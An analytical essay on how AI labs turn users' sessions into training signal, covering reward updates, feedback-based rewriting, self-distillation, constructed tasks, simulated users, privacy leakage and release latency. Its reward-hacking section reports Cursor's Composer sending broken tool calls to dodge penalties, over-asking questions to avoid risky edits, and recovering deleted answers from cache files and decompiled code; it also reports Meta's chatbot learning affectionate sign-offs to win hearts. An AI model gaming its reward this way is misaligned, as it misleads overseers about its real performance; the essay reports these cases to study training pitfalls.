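The model learns to prefer the right answer only when it trains on many sessions. If an agent had written "no value" straight away, the user would have kept all twelve lines and the edit would have earned an advantage of 0.40, so training would reinforce it more than the edit with the zero. But what users keep is an imperfect guide to quality, which makes the objective noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches of sessions before the model improves.

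Cursor tested the updates to Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Edits became 2.28% more likely to persist in the code, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting levels. If 60% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, the new figure would be about 61.4%. Each group would need roughly 10,000 independent edits before that difference was twice its standard error, so a company needs heavy traffic to detect such a gain. The results are good evidence that users' reactions can improve a model, but the improvement is small, and Cursor doesn't say how many updates it took.

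Frequent releases keep the data on-policy, meaning that the version being trained is the one that produced the sessions. Jackson and colleagues argue against using old data because the model may exaggerate a behaviour after it has stopped helping. For example, suppose a version explains its edits at great length and users prefer shorter explanations. After a few updates the explanations are short enough, but sessions with the old version still favour cutting them, so training on those sessions could make the explanations too short.

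In principle, a lab can correct for the age of a session by weighting it according to how likely the new version is to write the same text, compared with the old one. These weights soon become useless. If the new version gives each token in a 1,000-token reply a probability 1% lower than the old version did, the weight is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

and the session hardly counts. A new base model usually differs from its predecessor by much more than this, so a lab can't simply apply stored rewards to it as if it had written the old sessions itself.

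### Reward hacking in live products

Composer, Cursor's model, learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One was to send a broken tool call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor originally discarded any session in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so those sessions had no effect on the weights, whereas a genuine attempt at a hard task might have an expected advantage of −0.3. Cursor fixed this by keeping the sessions and counting the broken calls as bad examples.

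Composer also learned to ask a question when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are often useful. The agent in the sales report should probably have asked what to show for an empty day, and Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. But Composer's reward function never scored another question lower than an edit, so the model would have kept asking more and editing less. Cursor noticed the falling share of edits and changed the reward function, though it hasn't published the new one.

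Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, because people who need working code won't accept a trick. They treat each hack as a bug report about the training system. Their argument holds for hacks that annoy people, but users' annoyance didn't prevent either of Composer's hacks, because the reward didn't count it properly. Cursor found the excessive questions through its own monitoring.

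*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on the heart symbols that people can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so Meta trained a separate reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would. It then used those predictions, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

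In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving the heart predictions a small weight raised the number of hearts by 9.7%. With triple the weight, the number rose by 28%, but helpfulness fell further. Safety fell with both weights, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. When Meta optimised too hard for hearts, the model began ending replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model had correctly learned that people often use hearts to close a friendly conversation, and the chatbot learned to imitate those closings. Users have little reason to complain about an affectionate goodbye, just as many enjoyed the flattery of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

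### Replies as text

A reward scores a whole session, but users often say what was wrong with it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts such replies in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. About 27% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback on the last one, and this share was 83% after the fifth turn. Only 1.25% of all messages were praise.

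The method that Jin and colleagues propose is called reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. A model reads its original answer and the user's reply, then rewrites the answer accordingly. The rewrite y⁺ and the original y⁻ form a pair, and training tries to make this quantity large:

log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it made before training, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the model should separate the two answers. All probabilities depend on the conversation so far and on a short description of the user's tastes, which a model writes from that user's earlier conversations.

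Pairs locate a mistake better than a single score does. If the original repair of the sales report and its rewrite are identical up to the zero, everything before the zero has the same probability in both and cancels out, so most of the training is about what the agent should have written instead of the zero.

Many requests get no useful reply. For these, Jin and colleagues had the model write 64 answers and used a reward model, which also saw the description of the user's tastes, to choose the best and the worst as a pair. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both methods and compared each with a version that made less use of the users:

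| What the model trained on | AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | Arena-Hard (score) | WildChat users' requests (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.9% | 21.3 | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the feedback | 34.7% | 50.0 | 46.3% |
| Answers rewritten with the feedback | 35.2% | 51.2 | 52.0% |
| Answers chosen by a general reward model | 77.0% | 64.4 | 47.9% |
| Answers chosen for the particular user | 77.9% | 64.3 | 51.3% |

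Scores on the two general benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, rose a lot, but they rose almost as much when the training ignored what users had said. Users' feedback added half a point on one and 1.2 points on the other. It added 5.7 points on the WildChat requests, where a language model judged the answers and considered what each user seemed to like. In a study with ten people, the two RLHI models beat the original Llama in about 73% of comparisons. RLHI therefore looks more useful for matching people's preferences than for making a model more generally capable.

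Selecting data for quality mattered more than the feedback. When Jin and colleagues left out their quality filters, the rewrites gained only 2.5 points on users' requests and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks. They also found that training on conversations from 1,268 people improved the model more than training on the same amount of data from ten, which favours a lab with many customers. They may have weakened the feedback by trying to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. They replaced its answers with Llama's but kept the users' messages, so some complaints may have been about faults that the new answers didn't have.

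In a separate test, researchers simulated users who pointed to the wrong step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Training on the repaired solutions raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The hints came from paid annotators, and customers rarely check a proof that carefully.

### A model that has seen the reply

Hindsight self-distillation doesn't need a rewritten answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let one model play both student and teacher. The student sees the conversation x and the answer y. The teacher also sees the user's next message, o. For every token yᵢ in the answer, they calculate

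Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ÷ π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

Training discourages a token if the user's message makes it seem less likely, in which case Aᵢ is negative, and encourages it if the message makes it seem more likely.

In the sales report example, this method singles out the zero from the rest of the repair. Suppose the model gave the zero a probability of 0.70, but only 0.05 after reading that the programmer had replaced it with "no value". The advantage of that token is log(0.05 ÷ 0.70) ≈ −2.6. The probability of the command to run the tests might go from 0.90 to 0.91, for an advantage of about 0.01. Under the simple reward, both would have an advantage of 0.23. But the programmer changed the code without sending a message, so the lab would first have to record the change and describe it in words.

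The full objective compares the student's and the teacher's predictions for every possible token:

L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the bar over the teacher's π means that training holds the teacher fixed during each update. Minimising L lowers the probability of the zero and raises the probability of "no value", even though the agent never wrote it. In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used an estimate that takes less computation and is based only on the tokens in the answer. It gives the same update on average when the answer comes from the model in training.

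They trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 user replies and were chosen because they included feedback. The win rate of Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on four other tests rose by between 0.8 and 2.5 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard programming and mathematics. Two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, improved only slightly. When trained on a random sample of WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but did slightly worse in programming and mathematics.

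For a lab that wants to use stored traces, the source of the answers matters more than the size of the gains. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, yet users' feedback on them improved different, newer models. The method is only an approximation, since an exact correction would need token probabilities that the dataset doesn't contain, but it still worked far better than imitation. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the old models' answers, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. A lab could weaken a strong new model in the same way by training it to imitate its predecessor's sessions, but could still use the users' complaints in those sessions to improve it.

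The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time. Patel's estimate that models need a million times as many examples as people is about acquiring knowledge and skill. Changing a model's style evidently takes far fewer examples, at least when the simulated user is consistent.

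Cursor has used a similar method in a commercial model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error and then makes hundreds of correct calls. The one error hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake. For that turn only, it trains the model to match, without the reminder, the predictions it makes with the reminder. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and communication, but doesn't say whether any of them came from customers' replies. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) goes further towards online learning, with a system that extracts both a score and a textual hint from each user reply or tool result while the agent is in use.

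Long sessions make self-distillation harder. In the talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Malde reported that training became unstable in a model of about 120 billion weights when sessions had 50 to 100 tool calls. The teacher kept pushing the student back toward a different route, and the student learned to fill its reasoning with "wait", "maybe" and "but". Trajectory now gives less weight to steps where the teacher and student differ too much. Malde says the improved method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of long office tasks, but gives no scores.

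A hint can also give too much away. If the hint tells the teacher that a user can't log in because a security token has expired, the student may learn to give that reason without checking. Trajectory has a language model rewrite the hint as advice to look at the logs. In the sales report, a hint to use "no value" might teach the agent to use it everywhere, while a hint to check how the rest of the project treats missing data would teach a better habit.

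Denton ran into another limitation of stored traces with the coding agent that didn't submit its work. The old sessions contained almost no submissions, so the teacher could encourage the reasoning that leads to one but rarely the submission itself. Applied Compute then let the current model write one new step from a point in each old session, without running any tools, and the share of problems that the agent both solved and submitted rose further. This method needs no copy of the customer's systems, so it is practical for a lab that has only the traces.

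### Whether the feedback is worth using

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They collected 20,000 conversations for each experiment and had GPT-4o-mini write better answers, sometimes showing it the user's complaint and sometimes not. They then fine-tuned two older models, each with 7 billion weights, on those answers.

Including the complaint helped on MT-Bench, a test of short questions written by researchers. With WildChat data, it raised the Mistral-7B model's score from 5.77 to 6.32 out of 10. But it lowered scores on WildBench, which consists of longer requests from real users, in all four combinations of model and dataset. Mistral-7B's score with WildChat data fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Conversations that drew complaints were not especially useful, since a random selection of conversations did slightly better on WildBench.

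One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests are already clear. A model trained to satisfy wishes that users expressed only later may start guessing what users want instead of following their instructions. Training on the shop programmer's correction carries the same risk for any shop that wants zeros for empty days.

Rewarding a model for every answer that users thank it for would reinforce some of its safety failures. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare models, Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for harmful answers to encourage it to continue.

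In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback is useful and the evaluation is at fault. They first used a model to filter out feedback that expressed only one person's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The model classified only 48% of the complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question. They then asked two models to improve the original answers, with and without the remaining complaints.

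| Model improving the answer | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the answer with feedback when only that answer fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

As the last column shows, when Gemini 3 Flash needed the feedback to fix a problem, a stronger Gemini model chose the corrected answer only about a third of the time. In the other cases it preferred the uncorrected answer or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that when a model judges answers, it tends to miss the same mistakes it can't fix by itself. They found some support for this when they put errors into good answers. Gemini 3 Flash recognised the right correction 88% of the time when it could make the correction unaided, and 72% when it needed the feedback.

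Their measurements are somewhat biased towards feedback. The program that judged whether an answer fixed the problem was given the same complaint as the model that wrote the answer, so it may have passed answers just for doing what the complaint asked. On the real conversations, it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24). But agreement was good (0.81) in the experiment with deliberate errors, where the researchers knew what was wrong. In that experiment, feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller.

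The dispute matters for any lab that uses a model to select its training data. Jin and colleagues discard a rewrite if a reward model scores it lower than the original. This filter removes harmful suggestions, and without it their results collapsed. But it may also remove corrections that no model would have thought of, which are the lab's best reason to collect customers' traces. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only rewritten answers, not a model trained on them, so they haven't shown that better judges would reverse the poor WildBench results.

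In coding, a lab can avoid relying on unreliable judges by checking whether a correction passes a test or stays in the project. Cursor's live tests are also more convincing than a judge's opinion because they measured what users did with the new version's output.

### Tasks built around common failures

Labs can also use traces only to identify what their model does badly, then train it on tasks they create themselves. They first need enough sessions to distinguish common failures from ones that a single customer happened to encounter. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), for instance, combines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects to study where agents and developers come into conflict.

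*TRACE* (2026) describes an automated way of turning failures into training. An analysis agent compares failed attempts with successful ones and lists the abilities that the failed ones lack. It then checks every attempt against this fixed list, marking each ability as present, lacking or not relevant. Another model builds a separate practice environment for each ability whose absence accounts for many failures.

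The analysis of the sales report and similar sessions might show that agents invent values when data are missing. A lab could then build a task around a program that calculates average waiting times at a clinic, including for days without patients. Other files in the project would show that the clinic records missing data as "no value", and a hidden test would check that the agent had done the same. Without these clues, the task would only train the agent to guess what one customer wanted.

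Since a model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves, the lab also has to get the difficulty right. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MintAct*, describe how Apple prepared tasks for an agent that operates phones and computers. They had the agent try each task eight times and kept those it sometimes solved, preferably about half the time. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is

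1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% for p = 0.5, but only 34% for p = 0.95 and 15% for p = 0.02.

Tasks aimed at a model's weaknesses can stay in the useful range for some time. *SENTINEL* (2026) generates such tasks during training from the agent's latest failures. It made 114 attempts to write a task and accepted 97 of the results. By step 45 of one run on banking tasks, a model with 27 billion weights had mastered 22 of the generated tasks, could sometimes solve another 46 and had never solved 10.

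*TRACE* and *SENTINEL* both start from failures in environments the researchers already had, not from customers' sessions. They show that a lab can turn failures into good practice material, but not that customers' failures make better material than the lab's own. Customers' sessions should help most where the lab's environments differ from real work, for instance if its practice projects all have complete data and real projects often don't.

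Constructed tasks also create opportunities for reward hacking. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some, an agent had removed a feature from a working program and the model had to write it again. Cursor found that the model sometimes recovered the answer instead, once by working out the format of a leftover cache file and once by decompiling Java code. Customers' sessions seldom contain a deleted answer to recover, so this kind of cheating is mainly a problem with constructed tasks.

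Some tasks stay much closer to the original session. According to Baumann and colleagues, the benchmark SWE-Together turns sessions from their collection into tasks that an agent can run, with a simulated user who follows the real user's part in the conversation. Gao and colleagues also train on recorded visits to websites. Each recording contains everything that passed between the browser and the site, so an agent can practise on a copy without the site detecting it. This partly answers Patel's complaint about a thousand agents at Amazon's checkout, but a recording doesn't include how the site would have responded if the visitor had acted differently. Gao and colleagues also use artificial websites, written by a coding agent, that can respond to new actions.

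### Simulated users

A practice environment for an assistant usually needs someone to give instructions and object to bad work. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Labs often tell an assistant model to play the user, but the resulting user is unusually clear and patient.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to play the user. They took 343,951 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted in general terms. A Llama base model with 8 billion weights then learned to predict the user's messages from the summary and the conversation so far, the reverse of how labs usually train an assistant. It also learned when users stop replying, whereas GPT-4o, when playing a user, almost never ended a conversation at the right point.

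The trained simulator was harder for an assistant to work with. GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% on programming and mathematics problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the new simulator did. Real users may well be this difficult, since they leave things out and change their wording. But the new simulator revealed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added its own requirements. Some of the drop may therefore come from a small model describing the task poorly. Naous and colleagues didn't train an assistant against their simulator either, so it's unclear how much such training would help.

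They recommend simulated users for finding faults that affect many people, and real experts for fields such as law and science. A simulator trained on ordinary chats could learn to be vague about a sales report. But the lab would have to tell it in its instructions that an empty day shouldn't count as zero, and the lab would first have to learn that from somebody like the shop programmer.

### What leaks through

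Derived data can contain more of a customer's material than the name suggests. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit about the user's reaction, but the update it controls changes the probability of everything the agent wrote. An agent working on the shop's code will repeat the names of internal functions and sometimes whole lines, so a lab that learns from rewards still trains on this copied text, even if it masks the shop's files.

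When replies are used as text, the new model can also learn what the user wrote. Suppose an agent uses the wrong account number, and the customer replies with the right one. A model that rewrites the answer using the reply will include the number, and a teacher model that is given the reply will assign the number a higher probability. Training the new model towards either makes it more likely to produce the number. Trajectory's hint filter, which replaces an answer with advice on how to find it, should reduce this risk as well as improve learning.

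Built tasks expose the least, provided that the lab writes them from a general description of the failure. The clinic exercise contains none of the shop's code, but it does contain the shop's idea that an empty average has no value, which few companies would mind revealing. They would mind more if a task taught their pricing rule or an unusual method of detecting fraud to a model that competitors use, which it could do without containing any of the original code. The lab could limit itself to failures found at many companies, but then it would lose the rare knowledge that made some traces valuable.

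A simulated user needs more care because it learns to reproduce customers' messages directly. The lab can keep the simulator private and mask the simulator's messages when training the assistant. But a name or phrase the simulator has memorised may still appear in a practice conversation, where the assistant can repeat it and learn from its own reply.

### What a lab can keep when it changes its base

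The updates to Composer 1.5 changed that model's weights and couldn't simply be added to another model. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* describes training Composer 2 in realistic Cursor sessions, starting from Kimi K2.5, also the base of Composer 2.5. Cursor could reuse its tools, tasks and methods for measuring reactions, but the new models had to learn from them again. It had a good reason to repeat the training, because it found that a base with better knowledge of code reliably became a better agent.

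| Method | What the lab needs | Customer material that can reach the weights | What it can use again with a new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from live reactions | Heavy traffic with the current model | Text the agent wrote, including copied code | The reward model and the reward rules |
| Replies as text | Sessions in which users explain or correct a mistake | The agent's text and details from the reply | Stored sessions, rewritten answers and hints |
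| Built tasks | Enough sessions to find common failures | Customers' rules and methods, and any names the lab fails to remove | Tasks, environments and tests |
| Simulated users | Many users' messages | Phrases the simulator has memorised | The simulator |

Meta's experience suggests that a reward model can remain accurate across many new versions of a chatbot. Han and colleagues used theirs to score ten versions that they hadn't trained to earn hearts, and its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the change in real hearts. They recommend checking each new model with it before release. The farewells show why the same reward model is less reliable once a chatbot has been trained to score well on it.

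Stored replies also remain usable, as the experiments with old ChatGPT conversations showed, but like other traces they go out of date as models improve. Tasks built on traces go out of date too, but the lab can easily test for this by having the new model try each task several times, then drop those it always solves.

Tasks built on traces can also supply sessions for distilling the old model's progress into the new base. Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each kind of device, then trained a single model on the specialists' successful attempts. If a lab did the same from one generation to the next, the new base would learn from customers' reactions indirectly, through text that no customer wrote.

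## How long one cycle takes

Replies and tasks lose value while they are stored for a new base model, so it matters how soon the lab releases a model trained on them. Latency is the time from a user's session to that release. The period, the time between one such release and the next, can be much shorter. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 a month after Grok 4.5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The newest data in Grok 4.6's supplemental training were more than a month old by then.

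### Adding up the delays

The latency of a trace is a sum:

latency = wait for the outcome + cleaning + wait for the next run + training + post-training + testing + release

Suppose the shop's programmer merges the repaired sales report on the day the agent writes it, so the outcome takes no time. The lab needs a week to clean the trace, four weeks to train on it, three for post-training, two for safety tests and one to extend the release to everyone. If the trace is clean just as a training run begins, its latency is

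0 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11 weeks

If the trace is ready a day too late, it has to wait for the next run. For a lab that starts a run every ten weeks, this raises the latency to almost 21 weeks. When traces arrive evenly, their waits are spread evenly between zero and one period P, so the average wait is

(0 + P) ÷ 2 = P/2

The average trace therefore waits half a period longer than the newest one, which makes 16 weeks in this example. If the number of sessions a day doubles over the period, recent traces outnumber older ones, but the average extra wait falls only from 0.50 to 0.44 of a period.

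A lab can train one model while it tests the previous one, so its period can be shorter than its latency. When it is, the lab releases a successor before it has had time to learn from customers' use of the current model, and it can only apply those lessons in a later release.

### From five hours to half a year

The fastest documented loop is Cursor's, which takes five hours to update Composer using rewards. Users typically react within an hour of an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues. Cursor can't overlap these updates much, because each one should learn from sessions with the version then in service. Sessions that arrive while Cursor is calculating and testing an update come from the version about to be replaced, so Cursor has to drop them or accept slightly old data.

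Mid-training takes weeks. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), supplemental training used data generated as late as June 2026, and the company released the model on 12 August, when the newest data were six to ten weeks old. Part of that time went into post-training. When the base model for Grok 4.5 was finished, BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reported a plan to release it within two to three weeks, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If these steps took as long for Grok 4.6, three to eight weeks remained for cleaning the newest data and training on them.

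SpaceXAI doesn't say what the newest data were. They may have been synthetic text or engineering documents. The two months therefore show how fast the process can be, but they don't show that any customer's session went through it that quickly.

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), so the supplemental training of Grok 4.6 can't have included customers' sessions with the released Grok 4.5. In its EU summary, SpaceXAI gives June as the latest date for all the training data, although it adds that it continuously refines the model on newer data. Grok 4.5's own output reached Grok 4.6 sooner, because SpaceXAI could have Grok 4.5 write example sessions without waiting for customers. Grok 4.7, released in September, was the first version whose supplemental training could have included customers' sessions with Grok 4.5.

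Pre-training takes months. Grok 4.6 was released about seven months after its pre-training cutoff of January 2026. xAI gives the same cutoff for Grok 4.5, which reached customers in July, so the newest pre-training data took only five to six months to reach them. The gap is longer for Grok 4.6 because it reuses Grok 4.5's base model.

After two to three months, SpaceXAI replaced that base with a larger one for Grok 4.7. For comparison, the last row of the table applies Grok's latency to the 18 months that Kourabi and Patel reported for OpenAI's GPT-4o base. The averages assume that traces arrive evenly.

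| Loop | Newest data to release | Period | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer's reward updates | under 5 hours | 5 hours at best | about 5 hours |
| Grok's supplemental training | 6–10 weeks | 5 weeks | 9–13 weeks |
| Grok's pre-training | 5–6 months | 2–3 months | 6–8 months |
| Pre-training with a base kept for 18 months | 5–6 months | 18 months | 14–15 months |

In the last row, the average time between recording a trace and starting the training run that uses it is longer than the run itself. A lab that keeps its base models that long would gain more from replacing them sooner than from training faster.

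### What a training cutoff shows

Most companies publish a cutoff for each model, the date at which its training data or its knowledge of the world ends. The Claude dates below come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, its pages for single models, such as *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and the release months in its Transparency Hub. The cutoff for Opus 5 comes from an Anthropic comparison table. The Gemini release dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* and may be the dates of updates. The gaps are measured from the end of the cutoff month, so they could be up to four weeks longer where a company names only the month.

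| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 9–13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 13–18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 16 |
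| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 22 |
| Grok 4.5 | January 2026 (pre-training) | 8 July 2026 | 23 |
| Grok 4.6 | January 2026 (pre-training) | 12 August 2026 | 28 |

A knowledge cutoff is a guide to what a model knows about the world, but it doesn't show whether the training text included customers' sessions or how old any such sessions were. Later training stages can also use newer data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April as the model's knowledge cutoff, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, dates the newest training data to 6 August, four weeks before release. OpenAI's own web crawl for the model ended around May, so the August data came from another source. It could be users' sessions, synthetic text or contractors' work.

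Some of the data for Claude Opus 5 were even newer. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists data collected in July, at most about three weeks before the release. Anthropic acknowledges using chats and coding sessions, but its web crawler was also still running in July, so the newest data may have been web pages.

The EU form has separate questions about users' interactions with the model itself and with the company's other products. OpenAI answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, naming ChatGPT and Codex. This is probably because customers hadn't yet used GPT-6 Astra, in which case any traces in its training came from older models.

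A lab can also move the cutoff forward without replacing the base model. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may end in January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* has the same warning. Google probably kept an older base model and added newer text in later training, though neither card describes this. Where its knowledge does end in January 2025, Gemini 3.8 Flash was about 19 months out of date when it was released.

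Frequent releases can therefore hide a slow supply of new data. Google published model cards for three Flash models within about six weeks, all with the same March cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same January cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A newer model table from Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a June 2026 cutoff, the same as Fable 5.1. Among the models for which Anthropic lists dates, the cutoff advanced three times, from August 2025 to January, May and then June 2026, while the company released many more models. A shared cutoff doesn't prove that models share a base, but a new version number is weak evidence of new pre-training data when so many versions have the same cutoff.

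### How long a run lasts

The largest runs seem to take several months. *GPT-6*, an outside tracker's page on LifeArchitect, estimates that OpenAI pre-trained GPT-6 Astra from about January to July 2026 and continued reinforcement learning into late August. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called this its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors. If the estimate is right, the April data cutoff fell in the middle of pre-training. OpenAI would then have kept adding data after the run began, and could have included a trace from March in this run instead of the next one.

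Google may have been much faster with Gemini 4. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* assumed that pre-training started on 21 July 2026. It gave June 2027 as the median date for general availability, with a 10% chance of a release before mid-March. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and Google released it to everyone on 13 October, according to a second post by Kavukcuoglu. Unless pre-training began well before 21 July, Google completed the whole cycle in about 12 weeks.

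Mid-training is shorter mainly because it uses less text. The K2 Team's mid-training had about an eighth as many tokens as its pre-training. At that ratio and the same speed, a lab with a six-month pre-training run would need a little over three weeks for mid-training, though long sequences take more computing per token. This roughly fits the three to eight weeks left over in Grok 4.6's schedule.

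A lab can teach an old base model new lessons by continuing to train it. Kourabi and Patel describe labs that save the records of agents' practice runs and feed them back into mid-training. OpenAI's EU summary classifies GPT-6 Astra as a new model and applies the same disclosures to later releases in its "lifecycle", which suggests that OpenAI planned to build several releases on it. But a trace that comes too late for pre-training can't influence the broad knowledge the model learns at that stage, which would be expensive to change afterwards.

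### From finished model to public release

Safety work can take as long as training. Anthropic was using Mythos internally in February, and the public release came in June. According to its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure in April, and held back a general release until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

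The public model may not have been the one employees used in February, because Anthropic refers to a class of Mythos models and Mythos Preview was the first. Even so, safeguards probably account for much of the 18 weeks between Fable 5's cutoff and its release, and faster processors would not have shortened that part.

Other labs also release their strongest models in stages. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of testers with a focus on cyber defence. Google made the model generally available 13 days later. OpenAI also offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first. A restricted release delays the next cycle as well as the current one, because the lab collects fewer traces of the new model, from a narrower range of work.

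A lab can start learning from its employees' use of a model before releasing it. Anthropic reports in its summary for Opus 5 that it may train on data derived from employees' use of internal-only models. A lab can therefore apply some lessons from an unreleased model to its successor before customers have tried either.

How long testing takes depends on what has changed. Cursor can fit its tests into a five-hour cycle because each update changes Composer only slightly. Testing a new base model can take longer because the model may have abilities that the lab has no safeguards for yet. Patel argues that if labs updated a base model every day, testing it before each release would make little sense, and that governments wanting safety evaluations should inspect developers monthly or quarterly instead. His proposal would remove much of the testing time from each cycle, but a dangerous change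 could reach customers before the next inspection.

### Waiting for the outcome

Even Cursor expects feedback to slow down. Jackson and colleagues predict that agents will work longer in the background and that users may return only every few hours or less often. Cursor will then learn more from each reaction, because users will be judging complete pieces of work, but the five-hour cycle will be harder to maintain.

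Some mistakes take much longer to surface. If the shop programmer had not noticed the zero, someone might have found it only when the monthly average looked too low. Suppose Cursor waited 30 days to see whether each edit survived. At one release every five hours, the model in service would by then be

30 × 24 ÷ 5 = 144

versions newer than the one that wrote the edit. The reward would be more accurate but too old for Cursor's method. A lab that is collecting data for its next base could wait the same 30 days at little cost, since its cycle already takes several months. Slower loops are therefore better suited to outcomes that take weeks.

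Neither loop works well for a lawsuit that takes two years. If the lab waits for the verdict, the wait will be longer than all the other steps in the cycle combined, and the record will be of a model several generations old.

### What goes stale

A model's knowledge of news goes out of date fastest, but labs can update it without retraining the model. Willison quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5's standing instructions about a suspension under US export controls that happened after the model's training cutoff. Without the notice, the model might have denied the suspension. Web search and saved notes similarly provide current information about prices, software versions and a customer's projects.

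Other lessons can't be supplied so easily as text, and they age at different rates. Suppose a lesson loses half its value every h months. After a latency of L months, the share left is

2^(−L/h)

A lesson about a fast-changing code library might have a half-life of three months, and one about how to treat missing data a half-life of two years. These half-lives are guesses, but they show how much the choice of loop matters:

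| Average latency | Library lesson: value left | Missing-data lesson: value left |
|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks (mid-training) | 56% | 93% |
| 7 months (pre-training) | 20% | 82% |
| 15 months (pre-training, base kept for 18 months) | 3% | 65% |

The library lesson is hardly worth putting into pre-training, but the missing-data lesson would still be useful even after a long wait. The same trace can contain both. If the programmer had also replaced an outdated function in the sales report, the lab might do better to train the model on how to handle empty days and let it look up the function through search.

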